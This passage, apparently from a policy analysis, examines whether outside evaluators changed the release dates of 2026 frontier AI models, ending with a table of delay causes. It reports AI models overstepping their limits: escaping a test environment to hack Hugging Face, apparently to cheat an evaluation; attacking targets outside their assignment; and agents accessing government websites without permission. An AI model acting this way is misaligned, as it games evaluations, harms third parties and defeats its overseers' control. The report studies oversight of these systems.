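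CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration. He didn't say what they were, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found something dangerous or OpenAI only adjusted a few filters.

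The two sides also disagree about who made the decision. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that the June executive order rules out compulsory approval. This is legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take its main rival's best model off the market, so it would have found a request from the same government hard to refuse.

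### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next delay followed a security failure in July, when its models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Reuters reported on August 7 that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. On August 18, according to Axios, it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI hadn't given Astra a public launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how much these pauses delayed the release.

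The rollout began on September 3 with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI now classified Astra as Critical, so it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI released the model knowing that AISI had found it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, relying on its safeguards to block the behaviour.

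OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On September 28, it said it was holding the model back because its own researchers had concerns. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the model's unauthorised behaviour. A week before the announcement, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without permission.

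In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a model's rollout but couldn't say much about how the company reached it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight instead of a voluntary company process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car with unreliable brakes, but accepted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to hurt anyone.

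### Releases without one of the usual evaluators

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without letting AISI test them first. This was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had commented when Kelly's article appeared.

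These models may still have had other outside tests. But a company that follows such a request can get results from Britain's AISI, which has a larger budget and more published work than the American centre, only after launch. AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI, at least, didn't exclude it permanently.

Even a developer that works with outside evaluators can release before all their results are in, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Agent.

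### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for those models. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring, which reduces the danger from internal use.

News reports disagree about what the six-week delay refers to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says it refers to the release. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says it refers to the early training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The Scripps account fits better with Amodei's statement that the release pause would last until the filters improved. Scripps also reports that the training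 delay was a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger.

Anthropic had gone public on November 19, so delays could now disappoint shareholders as well as customers. Amodei called the delays "costly" and said the company would not stand by while competitors overtook it. He hoped the pause would encourage them to pause too.

By then, METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had evaluators working inside Anthropic. OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16, although thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that these groups have less access than Altman promised in September. Amodei wrote that "we found" the filters inadequate, which suggests that Anthropic's own staff discovered the problem. But one of the outside evaluators working there could have noticed it first, and the public might never learn who did.

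### How often did an outside result change the date?

These histories cover nine release decisions, counting the September 22 launches as one per company. In none of them is an independent evaluation known to have postponed the first release. In one case, an outside finding led the government to take Fable 5 off the market after its release. GPT-5.6 may be another, but the government asked for the limited release before CAISI's extra tests, and nobody has published the results.

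Outside results have changed developers' actions more often than their release dates. The gpt-oss reviewers improved a test, and Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed. The developers may have already allowed time for such fixes. A company that sets aside four weeks for evaluators before choosing a launch date does wait for them, but outsiders see no delay.

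Other delays never become public because the company never announced a date. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have stronger models they haven't released. An outside evaluator may have influenced some of the decisions not to release them. Evaluators may just as easily have raised serious concerns about models that the companies released on time. The known cases therefore don't show whether outside results matter more or less than they appear to.

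Evaluators can't always correct the public record. OpenAI reviewed METR's account of the gpt-oss work before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says this didn't affect its conclusions. The American centre has stopped publishing its research. After a lawsuit, the government released 132 pages about its testing framework, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed it only "very partly".

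Even if everything were public, nine decisions would be too few to show whether developers act on outside evaluations. The evaluator in the worked example fails 13.5% of systems. If developers always obeyed such an evaluator, there would still be a 27% chance that all nine systems passed and no release was visibly affected. The lack of a known delay is therefore not good evidence that developers ignore outside evaluations.

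Most of the causes below are the ones the companies gave. "Security" covers decisions about hacking ability or about the company's control over its own systems.

| Cause | What the developer delayed or withdrew | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | No known first release | None known |
| Internal tests | gpt-oss, July 2025 | About three weeks |
| Internal tests | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No new date announced |
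| Internal tests | Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Until the misuse filters improve |
| Security | Public access to abilities like those of Mythos Preview, from February 2026 | 15 weeks from first internal use |
| Security | Some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and part of OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Two weeks for the training; effect on the release unknown |
| Security | Early training of Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Six weeks |
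| Government request | General release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | 13 days |
| Government order after an outside finding | Fable 5, June 2026 | 18 days |
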